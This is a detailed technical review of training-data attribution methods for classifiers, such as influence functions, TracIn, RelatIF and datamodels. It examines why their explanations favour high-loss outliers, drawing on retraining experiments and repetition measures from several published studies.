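Hanawa and colleagues tested how often several methods ranked a plausible training example first. In their identical class test, the top example must have the label that the model predicted for the input being explained, so a dog is the wrong top example for an image classified as a cat. In their identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a model to distinguish them. If cats and frogs are merged, the top example for a correctly classified cat must still be a cat.

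Both tests used two image datasets, two text datasets and two small tables of measurements, with both logistic regression and neural networks. Each run used 500 random targets and was repeated ten times with newly trained models. The success rates below are averages over datasets and models. The models included differ slightly between explanation methods, because the embedding methods need a neural network and influence functions took too long on the largest network.

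| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient product | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| RelatIF | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Product of last-layer embeddings | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The gradient product is TracIn with the finished model as the only checkpoint. The gradient cosine divides that product by the lengths of both gradients, which removes the size of the residual but keeps its direction. With this change, nearly all of the class errors disappear. The gap is wider still when the class test requires all of the top ten examples to have the right label. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine passed this stricter test for 92% of targets, the gradient product for 15% and influence functions for almost none.

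Hanawa and colleagues explain the failures with a condition on lengths. Influence functions and the gradient product can both be written as $\phi(t)\cdot\phi(z)$. For the gradient product, $\phi$ is the gradient, and for influence functions it is the gradient multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$. A desirable example $i$ can score at most $\|\phi(t)\|\,\|\phi(i)\|$, which it reaches when it points in exactly the same direction as the target. An undesirable example $j$ is therefore certain to beat it if

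$$\|\phi(i)\|<\|\phi(j)\|\,\cos(\phi(t),\phi(j)).$$

When the features have length one, the gradient's length equals the size of the residual. The condition holds easily for the typical goldfish and the class outlier, because 0.02 < 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

On CIFAR-10, influence functions and the gradient product chose their top examples only from the few training images with very large $\|\phi\|$. The same images ranked first for many targets, whatever their class. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the direction of $\phi$ hardly mattered. Their news-headline data contain a similar case. For a headline about a poll in the US presidential race, which the model correctly classified as world news, influence functions returned a report labelled "sports" about the death of a Greek judoka. That report reads more like world news than sport, so it may well be a class outlier, although Hanawa and colleagues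 don't give its loss.

The results for logistic regression, where the factorisation is exact, are a closer test of the mechanism.

| Dataset | Gradient product, class | Gradient product, subclass | Influence functions, class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TREC (questions) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| AGNews (headlines) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
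| Vehicle (measurements) | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Segment (measurements) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

On four of the six datasets, the gradient product almost always found the right class, as one would expect if the sign of the residual decides it. Within the class, though, it often did little better than chance. If CIFAR-10's ten classes split evenly into two groups of five, a random pick from the correct group would find the right subclass with probability 0.20, and the gradient product scored 0.21. For the four kinds of headline, a random pick from the correct group would score 0.50, and the gradient product scored 0.54. These results are consistent with the size of the residual affecting the ranking more than similarity does.

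Both methods start from the same gradients, so the difference between the two class columns comes from the inverse Hessian. On CIFAR-10, adding the inverse Hessian lowered the success rate from 1.00 to 0.09, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. RelatIF, which divides out the length, raised the rate only to 0.13, so long gradients can't be the whole explanation there. The reversals of sign described above could account for the rest, as could errors in estimating the inverse, since this model has about 31,000 weights and was trained on only 5,000 photographs.

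Hanawa and colleagues measured $\|\phi\|$, which grows with the length of the feature vector as well as with the residual. An example can therefore have a large $\|\phi\|$ without a high loss. The dot product of embeddings doesn't involve the loss, yet it still does far worse than their cosine. Some of the photographs that came first for many targets may have had long feature vectors and only moderate losses.

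The class test assumes that a good explanation has the same label as the target. In Koh and Liang's fish example, pictures of dogs helped the network recognise a fish, so an explanation citing those dogs would fail the test. Hanawa and colleagues call their tests minimal requirements for explanations that users find convincing. A method can fail them and still correctly estimate how the training data affected the model, though only retraining can show whether the estimate is correct.

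### When the advantage shrinks

A class outlier outranks a typical example when its residual is larger by a greater factor than its similarity is smaller. In the goldfish example, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the outlier needs a residual more than three times as large, and its residual is 40 times as large. If the model gave the typical goldfish a probability of only 0.7, that example's residual would be 0.3 and its score 0.27, slightly more than the outlier's 0.24. The effect should therefore be weak at the start of training, when the model gives everything a probability near 0.5, and on noisy data where the model is unsure about most examples.

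The effect can persist after a network has fitted its whole training set. If every residual were exactly zero, all the scores would be zero and there would be no ranking, but real residuals only come close to zero, and the ranking depends on their ratio. With probabilities of 0.99 for the outlier and 0.9999 for the typical example, the ratio is 100, larger than before. Fitting the whole set does change which examples have the largest residuals. In the CIFAR-10N experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, a network that had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels no longer gave them clearly higher losses than the right ones. The scores from such a model can still concentrate on a few photographs, but these are less likely to be the mislabelled ones.

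In an experiment by Hammoudeh and Lowd, losses remained far apart, and explanation methods often missed the low-loss examples that had decided a prediction. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as "airplane", so the 150 zeros as a group decided these predictions. But none of the methods tested (influence functions, representer points and two forms of TracIn) consistently ranked training zeros among the top five examples for these predictions, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

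The networks learned the zeros so easily that the zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs' losses, both during training and at the end. The two forms of TracIn did up to ten times better than the methods that use only the final model, because they include stages of training when the zeros still had high losses. But the loss of a typical zero varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single epoch. The form of TracIn that counts an example only at the steps that used it therefore gave very different scores to zeros with similar influence, depending on when in the epoch each appeared.

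## Whether the wide influence is real or produced by the estimate

An explainer that returns the same odd photograph for hundreds of targets might be right. A high-loss example usually has a large gradient, so training on it greatly changes the parameters, which affect every prediction. Barshan and colleagues hold that outliers and mislabelled examples therefore have a large global influence, and that influence functions detect it. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that large gradients have large effects on a model, but they argue that the approximations used to compute the scores exaggerate the role of gradient size and so hide low-loss examples that matter more.

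The wide influence could be both real and exaggerated by the estimate, since an outlier can change the whole model and still rank too high for a particular target. The only direct test is to retrain the model without some of the examples and see which predictions change.

### Removing the top example

Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST until it converged and chose 100 test images at random as targets. For each target, they removed the training image with the highest influence-function score and retrained the model with the same random seed. They repeated this with the top image from each of two versions of RelatIF. One version divides the score by the change in the parameters, and the other divides it by the expected change in the loss. As a baseline, they removed the target's nearest neighbour among the training images. The table gives the mean over the 100 targets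 and its standard error.

| Removed image | Change in the target's loss | Change in the parameters | Change in the training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top by influence functions | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| Top by RelatIF (parameters) | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| Top by RelatIF (loss) | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

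The change in the parameters is the distance between the old and the new weights. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in loss over the training set. (Barshan and colleagues also call it a root mean square, but then removing one digit would change a typical training image's loss by about 0.88, more than 80 times the change for the target.)

The images selected by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far as those selected by RelatIF, and changed the training losses 11 to 13 times as much. These gaps are many times larger than the standard errors. At least in this model, the high-scoring images' unusually large effect on the model as a whole is real, not an artifact of the score.

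They also had the largest mean effect on the targets, but the lead over RelatIF is only about 0.002, which is smaller than the standard error of either mean. All the methods used the same targets, so a paired comparison might show a difference between them, but the published figures don't. Barshan and colleagues conclude that RelatIF finds examples with a comparable effect on the target and a much smaller effect on everything else. One can also conclude from this result that a user who wants the training image that contributed most to a prediction has no reason here to reject the outlier.

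All of these effects on the target are small. A rise of 0.0106 in the loss corresponds to a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.89, so the "most influential" example may change the prediction by only one percentage point.

The last column is also weaker evidence of wide influence than it appears. If the model trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and the change were spread evenly, each image's loss would change by 0.0036, about a third of the change for the target. A single image whose loss changed by 0.88 would produce the same value in that column. The removed image is an obvious candidate, because its loss rises once the model no longer trains on it. Wide influence is still plausible, because logistic regression has one weight per pixel and class, and handwritten digits share many pixels. A shift in the weights therefore affects many images, though the table doesn't report how many.

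Logistic regression is also the most favourable case for influence functions. Its loss has a single minimum, and Barshan and colleagues trained the model until it reached that minimum, so the assumptions behind the formula roughly hold.

### The low-loss penalty

Gradient-based scores contain the training example's residual, so examples that the model fits well tend to get smaller scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They demonstrate it mainly on the frog and aeroplane task, where the usual methods often missed the 150 handwritten zeros that had determined how the networks classified new zeros.

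Hammoudeh and Lowd chose frogs and aeroplanes because, of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, this pair came closest to an even split when networks trained only on the photographs had to classify zeros. The average error rate was 47.5%, so the 10,000 photographs did little overall to favour either answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd then trained 30 networks from different random starting weights and, for each one, ranked the training data by its influence on one randomly chosen test zero.

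They graded each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the list, precision is the share of examples so far that are zeros, and recall is the share of the 150 zeros found so far. The area is 1 if all the zeros come first. For a random order it is about 0.015, the share of zeros in the training data. Dividing each gradient by its own length, which removes the low-loss penalty, increased the area by up to 25 times, and the top five examples were now consistently zeros. The networks and the gradient directions had not changed, so the gradient lengths must have kept the zeros low in the ranking.

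This is good evidence that an explanation can miss the cause of a prediction, but weaker evidence that the individual scores were wrong. The 150 zeros decided the prediction together, so, as with any near-copies, the correct leave-one-out influence for each may be close to zero.

Removing a group of training examples together can have a much larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Suppose 150 identical zeros share a feature that no photograph has, and a small model has one weight for that feature. Training minimises the total loss on the zeros plus a penalty of 0.05 times the squared weight. The weight settles at 5.59, which gives a new zero a probability of 0.996 for "airplane" and a loss of 0.0037. Training without one of the zeros raises that loss by 0.00002. Training without all 150 leaves the weight at 0, the probability at 0.5 and the loss at 0.69. The 150 separate effects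 add up to 0.003, less than a two-hundredth of the effect of removing the whole group.

In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same pattern in real models. The effect of a coherent group of examples often exceeds the sum of the individual effects, and each further deletion from the group tends to matter more than the last. They also report that Koh and colleagues found that adding up influence-function scores tends to underestimate a group's effect, although the sums still rank groups fairly well. This suggests that part of the problem comes from measuring the effect of one example at a time, which even an exact leave-one-out calculation would do.

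The frogs at the top of the influence-function ranking are harder to justify. The ranking is meant to estimate how much removing a single training example would change a prediction, so it is wrong if removing one frog changes the prediction for a zero even less than removing one zero does. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the case, because it compared networks trained with all of the zeros to networks trained with none.

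Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the penalty to matter most for patterns that a network learns easily. Networks tend to learn simple, distinctive features early and then make very confident predictions from them, even when those features don't generalise. Someone who plants examples to manipulate a classifier often relies on such features, so the planted examples can have very low losses even while controlling the prediction.

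### Removing larger groups of ordinary examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested rankings on data without planted examples. They trained a network on eight CIFAR-10 classes, then fine-tuned it to separate the remaining two. They chose target test images that the fine-tuned networks misclassified in 10–20% of runs, so that even a modest change in the training data would show. They removed the highest-ranked few percent of the training data, fine-tuned 20 new models on the rest, and counted how often these misclassified the target. A better ranking should produce more errors. The results are averages over five pairs of classes, with 30 targets per pair.

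Influence functions and both forms of TracIn did much better than random removal, so their scores contain real information about what supports a prediction, even with the low-loss penalty. Representer points did worse than random removal, so Hammoudeh and Lowd left them out of the comparison. Scores with normalised gradients did as well as the originals or better at every fraction of the data removed. For influence functions, this advantage shrank as more data was removed.

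This result supports the second position more directly than the zeros do, because it compares rankings by what happens after retraining and uses ordinary photographs. But the groups of removed images are large. Two CIFAR-10 classes together have 10,000 training images, so removing 1% means removing 100. A ranking may have the best 100 images to remove at the top without having the most influential one first, and an explanation shows only the first few.

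In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd judge that gradient size has a significant effect on training, but that existing estimators often overemphasise it and so produce rankings that are not "semantically meaningful". A ranking can be accurate, however, and still make little sense to a person. On MNIST, influence functions often chose unusual or misclassified digits that looked little like the target, and retraining confirmed that such choices had a large effect on the model.

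For deep networks there is more reason to doubt the estimates themselves. The survey summarises an analysis by Bae and colleagues, who identify three main sources of error in influence functions:

- The formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model, while leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping changes the curvature that the formula uses.
- Training usually stops before the parameters reach a minimum.

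Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were, rather than the effect of full retraining without it. If so, an example's high scores for many targets don't show that full retraining would change those predictions, because the estimated quantity already limits such changes.

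### Evidence from thousands of retrained networks

Methods that rely on retraining don't penalise training examples for having low loss. If a datamodel gives the same high-loss photograph a large weight for many targets, the length of the photograph's gradient can't be the reason, which would suggest that the influence is real. However, Nematov and colleagues found that datamodels approximate influence well in general but perform poorly on outlier targets, where models trained by the same procedure disagree. A datamodel's weights for such a target combine results from models that answered "dog" and models that answered "fish", so the photograph may matter on average and still have had little to do with the answer that the user's model gave.

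Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used retraining to look for strong effects of single examples. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training data. They measured each training image's influence on each test image as how much more often networks classified the test image correctly when trained with the training image than without it. An image's influence on itself is its memorisation score, and the images with high scores were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

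They then counted the pairs in which both images had the same label, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and the influence was at least 0.15. An influence of 0.15 means the training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
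| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended this strongly on only one training image, and most of the training images appeared in only one pair. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images passed the memorisation threshold but there were only 1,015 pairs, so at least 94% of the memorised images had no effect of this size on any test image of their own class. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, and when the influence exceeded 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs.

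Feldman and Zhang checked the effect by training 100 networks with all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and 100 without them. Removing the images lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed, even though the networks had lost up to 1,015 training images that they would otherwise have memorised.

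These results are evidence against the idea that one odd example strongly affects many predictions in a network of this kind, but they can't rule out a weak effect on many predictions. On CIFAR-100, about 2,800 networks were trained with any given image and 1,200 without it, so the standard error of an influence estimate can reach 0.017. The one-point change in the MNIST experiment would be indistinguishable from that noise. Feldman and Zhang also looked only for helpful effects within a class, so their counts would not include a mislabelled dog image that makes every other dog slightly harder to recognise.

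The memorised images also differ somewhat from class outliers. A network that memorises a mislabelled image gives it a low loss by the end of training, and can do so without changing many other predictions. A logistic regression on pixels often can't fit such an image, so the image's loss stays high and it keeps affecting weights that every prediction uses. This difference could explain much of the apparent conflict between Barshan and colleagues' results and Feldman and Zhang's.

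Another of Feldman and Zhang's experiments fits this explanation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its embeddings fixed, and retrained only a linear classifier on them, 4,000 times. Only 38 training images passed the memorisation threshold, compared with 18,099 for the full networks. Yet 457 pairs still had an influence of at least 0.15, and in most of them Feldman and Zhang saw no visual similarity. They treat this as a failure because they wanted a faster substitute for the full networks, and the influence estimates were much worse for that purpose. But the estimates come from actually retraining the linear classifiers, so they show that when only the last layer learns, one training image can strongly affect the classification of an image that looks nothing like it.

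If the dog and fish classifier kept its pretrained layers frozen, it resembled these linear classifiers, and it is more credible that a training image really influences unrelated-looking targets there than in a network whose layers were all trained. Even so, 457 pairs is a small number for 50,000 training images, and it doesn't support the idea that a single photograph strongly affects hundreds of targets.

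### The randomness of training

Differences between training runs can hide or mimic the effect of deleting one example. Barshan and colleagues largely avoided this by using a model with a single minimum and keeping the seed fixed. A fixed seed helps less in a deep network, because a small early change can lead training to a quite different solution.

The alternative is to average over many runs, but this soon requires a lot of compute. Feldman and Zhang note that estimating one example's leave-one-out influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. For $\sigma=0.1$, that is about 100 runs per example, or about 5 million for a training set of 50,000. Detecting a change of 0.01 in the probability of a correct answer would require a $\sigma$ of around 0.005, or about 40,000 runs per example. Training on random subsets takes less compute because each run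 provides information about every training example at once.

Strong effects are largely reproducible despite this randomness. Feldman and Zhang ran their CIFAR-100 selection twice, with 2,000 new networks each time, and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. The two sets agreed noticeably less with thresholds near 0.1. Feldman and Zhang also found similar pairs with different network architectures, as long as the architectures were about equally accurate. The weak, widespread effects that would make a class outlier globally influential are therefore much harder to confirm than influences of 0.15 or more.

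Noise in retraining also complicates the case against influence functions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey cites Basu and colleagues, who report that the accuracy of influence functions as estimates of leave-one-out influence can suffer from the starting weights, the network's width and depth, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and even the choice of target. Nematov and colleagues cite a later study by Epifano and colleagues, who found the method less fragile and objected to the test used to judge it. When a score disagrees with the result of retraining, the score may be wrong, or the retrained network may differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.

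Averaging influence over training runs removes this ambiguity but, as with datamodels, the result no longer describes the one model that made the prediction. According to the survey, an example's influence can vary substantially between runs, so a photograph with a low average influence may still have had a large influence on the classifier a user wants to understand.

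## How often explanations repeat and how relevant they are

Testing whether an odd photograph really influences hundreds of predictions requires a great deal of retraining, but counting how often an explainer returns it requires only the explanations. Nematov and colleagues define three measures of repetition and one of relevance, and use them to compare influence functions, datamodels, TracIn and RelatIF on the same classifier.

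### Four measures

Let $E(t)$ be the set of $N$ training examples that an explainer returns for the target $t$. The popularity of a training example $x$ is the share of targets whose explanation contains it:

$$\text{Pop}(x)=\Pr_t\,[x\in E(t)].$$

The active domain is the number of different training examples that the explainer uses over all targets:

$$\text{Dom}=\Big|\bigcup_t E(t)\Big|.$$

For two explanations $A$ and $B$, one can divide the number of examples they share by the number that appear in either of them, a ratio known as Jaccard similarity:

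$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Overlap, or Over for short, is the average of $J$ over pairs of targets.

Relevance is the average similarity between a target and the examples in its explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Rel}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac1N\sum_{x\in E(t)}\text{sim}(t,x)\right].$$

Suppose an explainer returns {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} for three targets. Example a has a popularity of 1, and the others have 1/3 each. The active domain is 4, out of a possible 6. Any two lists share one of their three distinct examples, so the overlap is 1/3. If a has a similarity of 0.2 to every target and the other example in each list has 0.8, the relevance is 0.5.

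The active domain can fail to reveal a dominant example because it counts each distinct example once, however often it appears. Suppose two explainers each return one example for each of ten targets. The first returns example a for seven targets and b, c and d for one each. The second returns a and b for three targets each, and c and d for two each. Both have an active domain of 4, but the overlap is 0.47 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

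Overlap also sets a minimum for the highest popularity. The popularities of all training examples add up to $N$, and two explanations drawn independently share $\sum_x\text{Pop}(x)^2$ examples on average. Together the two contain at least $N$ different examples, so

$$\text{Over}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_x\text{Pop}(x)^2\;\le\;\max_x\text{Pop}(x).$$

An overlap of 0.14 therefore means that at least one training example appears in at least 14% of the explanations.

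Measures of repetition are informative only alongside a check that the examples are relevant to the target. An explainer that picked two of 1,800 photographs at random for each target would have an overlap below 0.001, but its explanations would be worthless. Noise in the scores also reduces repetition, because it spreads the top ranks over many examples.

### The dog and fish experiment

Nematov and colleagues added two layers to InceptionV3 to classify the 1,800 dog and fish photographs, and measured relevance by the cosine similarity of embeddings. The table gives their results for explanations made up of two, five and ten examples.

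| Measure | Examples per explanation | IF | Datamodels | TracIn | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Relevance | 5 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 10 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Overlap | 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Overlap | 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

RelatIF has the highest relevance and the lowest overlap at every length. With two examples per explanation, two explanations that share one example have an overlap of 1/3, and identical explanations have an overlap of 1. The share of pairs with anything in common is therefore between one and three times the average overlap, which gives 14% to 42% for influence functions, 4% to 12% for datamodels, and 2% to 6% for RelatIF. At least one photograph appeared in 14% or more of the influence-function explanations, while a training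 photograph appears on average in 2/1,800 of them, or about 0.1%.

TracIn's explanations repeat the most. With five examples per explanation, its overlap is 0.56, which means that some photograph appeared in more than half of all explanations. An explainer that gave one fixed list for every dog and another for every fish would have an overlap of 0.5 if the classes were equally common. TracIn's overlap is higher, so it must have returned some photographs for both classes, unless one class was more common among the targets. This would be expected if the ranking used absolute values, because a class outlier can then rank high for both classes.

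The table gives TracIn's average similarity over the ten highest-ranked examples as 0.27, which is probably a misprint. The five highest-ranked examples averaged 0.55, so the average over ten would be 0.275 even if the other five had no similarity to the target. Nematov and colleagues also write that the methods other than RelatIF had similar relevance scores, which doesn't fit a value half as large as the others.

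With both methods, the two examples a user would see first resembled the target slightly less than the next three did. For influence functions, the top two had an average similarity of 0.50, and the relevance figures imply an average of about 0.53 for the examples ranked third to fifth. For RelatIF, the top two averaged 0.74, and the figures imply averages of about 0.77 for the third to fifth and 0.60 for the sixth to tenth.

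Nematov and colleagues don't report how many targets they used or how much the results vary between training runs. The difference between influence functions and RelatIF is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on a particular run, but the difference in overlap between datamodels (0.04) and RelatIF (0.02) might.

#### Popularity and loss

Nematov and colleagues also plotted the distribution of popularity for each method. For influence functions, datamodels and TracIn, a few photographs were far more popular than the rest. The differences were smaller for RelatIF, but some photographs still stood out. They based their finding that the most popular photographs usually had high losses on separate plots of popularity against loss, and they don't give a correlation.

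Datamodels, whose scores don't contain the residual, also favoured high-loss photographs, so some of these photographs probably do affect many predictions. With two examples per explanation, the overlap for datamodels was less than a third of that for influence functions. With ten, the gap was smaller, at 0.10 for datamodels and 0.16 for influence functions. The gradient-based estimate may add repetition of its own, or the datamodels may have been noisy. A datamodel fitted on too few trained networks has unreliable weights, which spread its top places over more photographs, and Nematov and colleagues don't report how many networks they trained.

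The loss axis in these plots runs only from 0 to 0.05. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm and the axis covers all the photographs, the model gave each photograph's label a probability of at least about 0.95. The popular photographs would then have high losses only relative to the others, and the model would have classified them correctly and confidently. This seems to conflict with the description of them as difficult for the model.

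This is consistent with the formula for the scores, which depends only on the ratio between residuals. A photograph with a predicted probability of 0.95 has 500 times the residual of one at 0.9999. The axis may also leave out some photographs, or the losses may be on a different scale, for example if they were divided by the training batch size.

### Why the active domain falls for longer explanations

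The published active domain values are fractions. For influence functions, they fall from 0.095 with two examples per explanation to 0.059 with five and 0.040 with ten. Nematov and colleagues state that one can scale the active domain to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the number of training examples. *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*, Nematov's 2024 summary of his doctoral research, gives the same divisor.

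With a divisor of 1,800 photographs, the values can't fall as the lists grow from two photographs to ten if the explainer returns the top of a fixed ranking. Each list of ten would contain the list of two for the same target, so the longer lists could only add photographs to the active domain. Yet the values fall from 0.095 to 0.040, which is a drop from 171 photographs to 72.

The values do make sense if the divisor is the number of targets times $N$, the largest number of different examples that the explanations could contain. In the toy case this gives 4/6. Longer explanations then increase both the number of different examples and the maximum, and the fraction falls if the maximum grows faster. The table shows what the published values imply under each reading. The last column is per 100 targets because the number of targets is unknown.

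| Method | Published values for 2, 5 and 10 examples | Photographs if the divisor is 1,800 | Photographs per 100 targets if the divisor is the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 0.095, 0.059, 0.040 | 171, 106, 72 | 19, 30, 40 |
| Datamodels | 0.21, 0.10, 0.06 | 378, 180, 108 | 42, 50, 60 |
| TracIn | 0.017, 0.017, 0.018 | 31, 31, 32 | 3.4, 8.5, 18 |
| RelatIF | 0.366, 0.22, 0.15 | 659, 396, 270 | 73, 110, 150 |

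If the divisor is the maximum, the number of photographs rises with the length of the explanation for all four methods, as it should. But this divisor is inferred from the numbers. Nematov and colleagues may instead have used fewer targets for the longer explanations, for example, or recomputed noisy scores each time so that the longer lists didn't contain the shorter ones. The AIDE paper's code may show which divisor they used.

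The choice of divisor doesn't change how the methods compare at a given length, as long as all four explained the same targets. With two examples per explanation, RelatIF used almost four times as many different photographs as influence functions, and TracIn used less than a fifth as many. Comparisons with other experiments are less reliable. If the maximum is the divisor, adding targets usually lowers the fraction, because the new explanations increasingly repeat photographs that have already appeared.

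### Counts over 10,000 targets

Barshan and colleagues published raw counts for a logistic regression trained on MNIST and a small convolutional network, with 24,234 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they took the strongest supporter or the five strongest, then pooled these and removed duplicates. They also averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the pooled images, where a higher probability means a lower loss.

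In the table, the mean probability is in brackets. The last column shows the calculated number of different images expected from random picks, assuming the full training sets of 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Data and list length | IF | RelatIF (parameters) | RelatIF (loss) | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 1 | 2,704 (0.17) | 8,582 (0.93) | 8,776 (0.94) | 9,200 |
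| MNIST, top 5 | 4,984 (0.27) | 29,317 (0.92) | 30,431 (0.93) | 33,900 |
| CIFAR-10, top 1 | 2,279 (0.43) | 8,264 (0.92) | 8,336 (0.93) | 9,100 |
| CIFAR-10, top 5 | 4,869 (0.51) | 26,381 (0.91) | 26,550 (0.92) | 31,600 |

Explaining 10,000 targets with five examples each takes 50,000 examples, counting repeats. Influence functions drew these from fewer than 5,000 different images on each dataset, so each of those images appeared in about ten explanations on average. With the parameter-based version of RelatIF, the average was 1.7 on MNIST and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. The number of different images RelatIF used is not far below the number for random selection, so there is little room to reduce repetition further.

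An average of ten explanations out of 10,000 is a popularity of 0.1%, much less than the 14% or more that at least one photograph reached in the dog and fish experiment. But a few images could account for a large share of the places in the explanations. Barshan and colleagues show one high-loss digit that was the strongest supporter of several test images, though they don't report how often the most popular images appeared. The number of classes may also matter, because supporters often have the target's label. With ten classes, a single outlier will rarely support as many targets as it could with two.

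These counts also support the inference about the active domain. For influence functions on MNIST, increasing the explanations from one to five examples raises the number of different images from 2,704 to 4,984 but lowers their share of the maximum from 0.27 to 0.10. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 0.23 to 0.10. Nematov and colleagues' values decline in the same way.

The mean probabilities suggest that the repeated images were more unusual on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the strongest supporters had a mean probability of 0.17, so the model must have given at least two thirds of them a probability below 0.5. It fitted these images badly, and many are plausible class outliers. On CIFAR-10, the five strongest supporters had a mean probability of 0.51. That probability corresponds to a loss of 0.67, which is unremarkable for a network that classified only 73% of test images correctly.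 Explanations on CIFAR-10 were about as repetitive as on MNIST, so moderately uncertain images can also dominate explanations. This may be partly because long feature vectors also raise an example's scores, as Hanawa and colleagues found.

These averages count each image once, no matter how many explanations contain it. If the images that appear in the most explanations also have the highest losses, the examples users see would have a lower mean probability than the table shows.

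The images RelatIF selected on CIFAR-10 had a mean correct-label probability of 0.91 or more, which probably isn't typical of the training data either. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the mean probability it gives to the correct label can't exceed that accuracy, which was 0.73 on the test images. The mean on the training images may have been somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to have reached 0.91 with such a small network. RelatIF therefore seems to have selected images that were easier than average for the model. A low loss alone doesn't make an image typical, although Barshan and colleagues describe RelatIF's examples as more typical.

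### Surnames and text messages

For text, Barshan and colleagues trained a network that reads a surname letter by letter and predicts its language of origin. The data contain 20,000 surnames from 18 languages, and the network correctly classified 71% of the held-out names. They computed influence from the last layer only, so each gradient was exactly a residual multiplied by an embedding.

For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, they list six supporters from each method.

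| Influence functions | RelatIF |
|---|---|
| Tokovoi | Gasyukov |
| Nasikan | Tsayukov |
| Bakai | Tzarakov |
| Mihailutsa | Tzayukov |
| Jugai | Haryukov |
| Mikhailutsa | Tsarakov |

All twelve names are labeled "Russian". The network misclassified all six in the influence-function list as Japanese. The six from RelatIF all end in "kov", like the target, which suggests an obvious reason why the network considers "Vasyukov" Russian. But the RelatIF list is also repetitive, since Tsarakov and Tzarakov look like two spellings of one name, as do Tsayukov and Tzayukov. Measures that compare explanations of different targets don't detect repetition within a single explanation.

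The example fits the residual account well, since a Russian name that the network misclassifies as Japanese has a large residual. It doesn't show how often Tokovoi or Bakai appeared as explanations for other names. Whether such a name is a bad explanation depends on whether the network would still classify "Vasyukov" as Russian if trained without it, and Barshan and colleagues didn't retrain this network to find out.

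Nematov and colleagues measured repetition in explanations of text messages more systematically in the AIDE paper, using a test of continuity. Continuity means that similar inputs with the same prediction should get similar explanations, and dissimilar inputs should get different ones. They picked 100 test messages at random from the SMS collection and found the ten most similar and ten least similar messages for each, giving 2,000 pairs. For each pair, they compared the similarity of the messages' embeddings with the similarity of their explanations. If an explainer returns the same outliers for everything, the explanations of dissimilar messages will look alike and the correlation between the two similarities will be weak.

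They compared explanations using a fuzzy version of Jaccard similarity, which matches the examples in the two lists. Presumably this gives partial credit when the lists contain similar but not identical messages. The correlations were 0.91 for both RelatIF and their own method, AIDE; 0.79 for influence functions; 0.61 for datamodels; and −0.11 for TracIn. They repeated the test on the dog and fish pictures, using 50 targets because that collection is smaller, and report the same trend.

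Nematov and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to class outliers that appear in all explanations. This is plausible for TracIn, which gave dissimilar messages identical explanations. It is less convincing for datamodels, which had the second-lowest overlap on the images but a lower correlation than influence functions on the messages. Noisy weights could also lower the correlation, because two similar messages would then get different explanations by chance.

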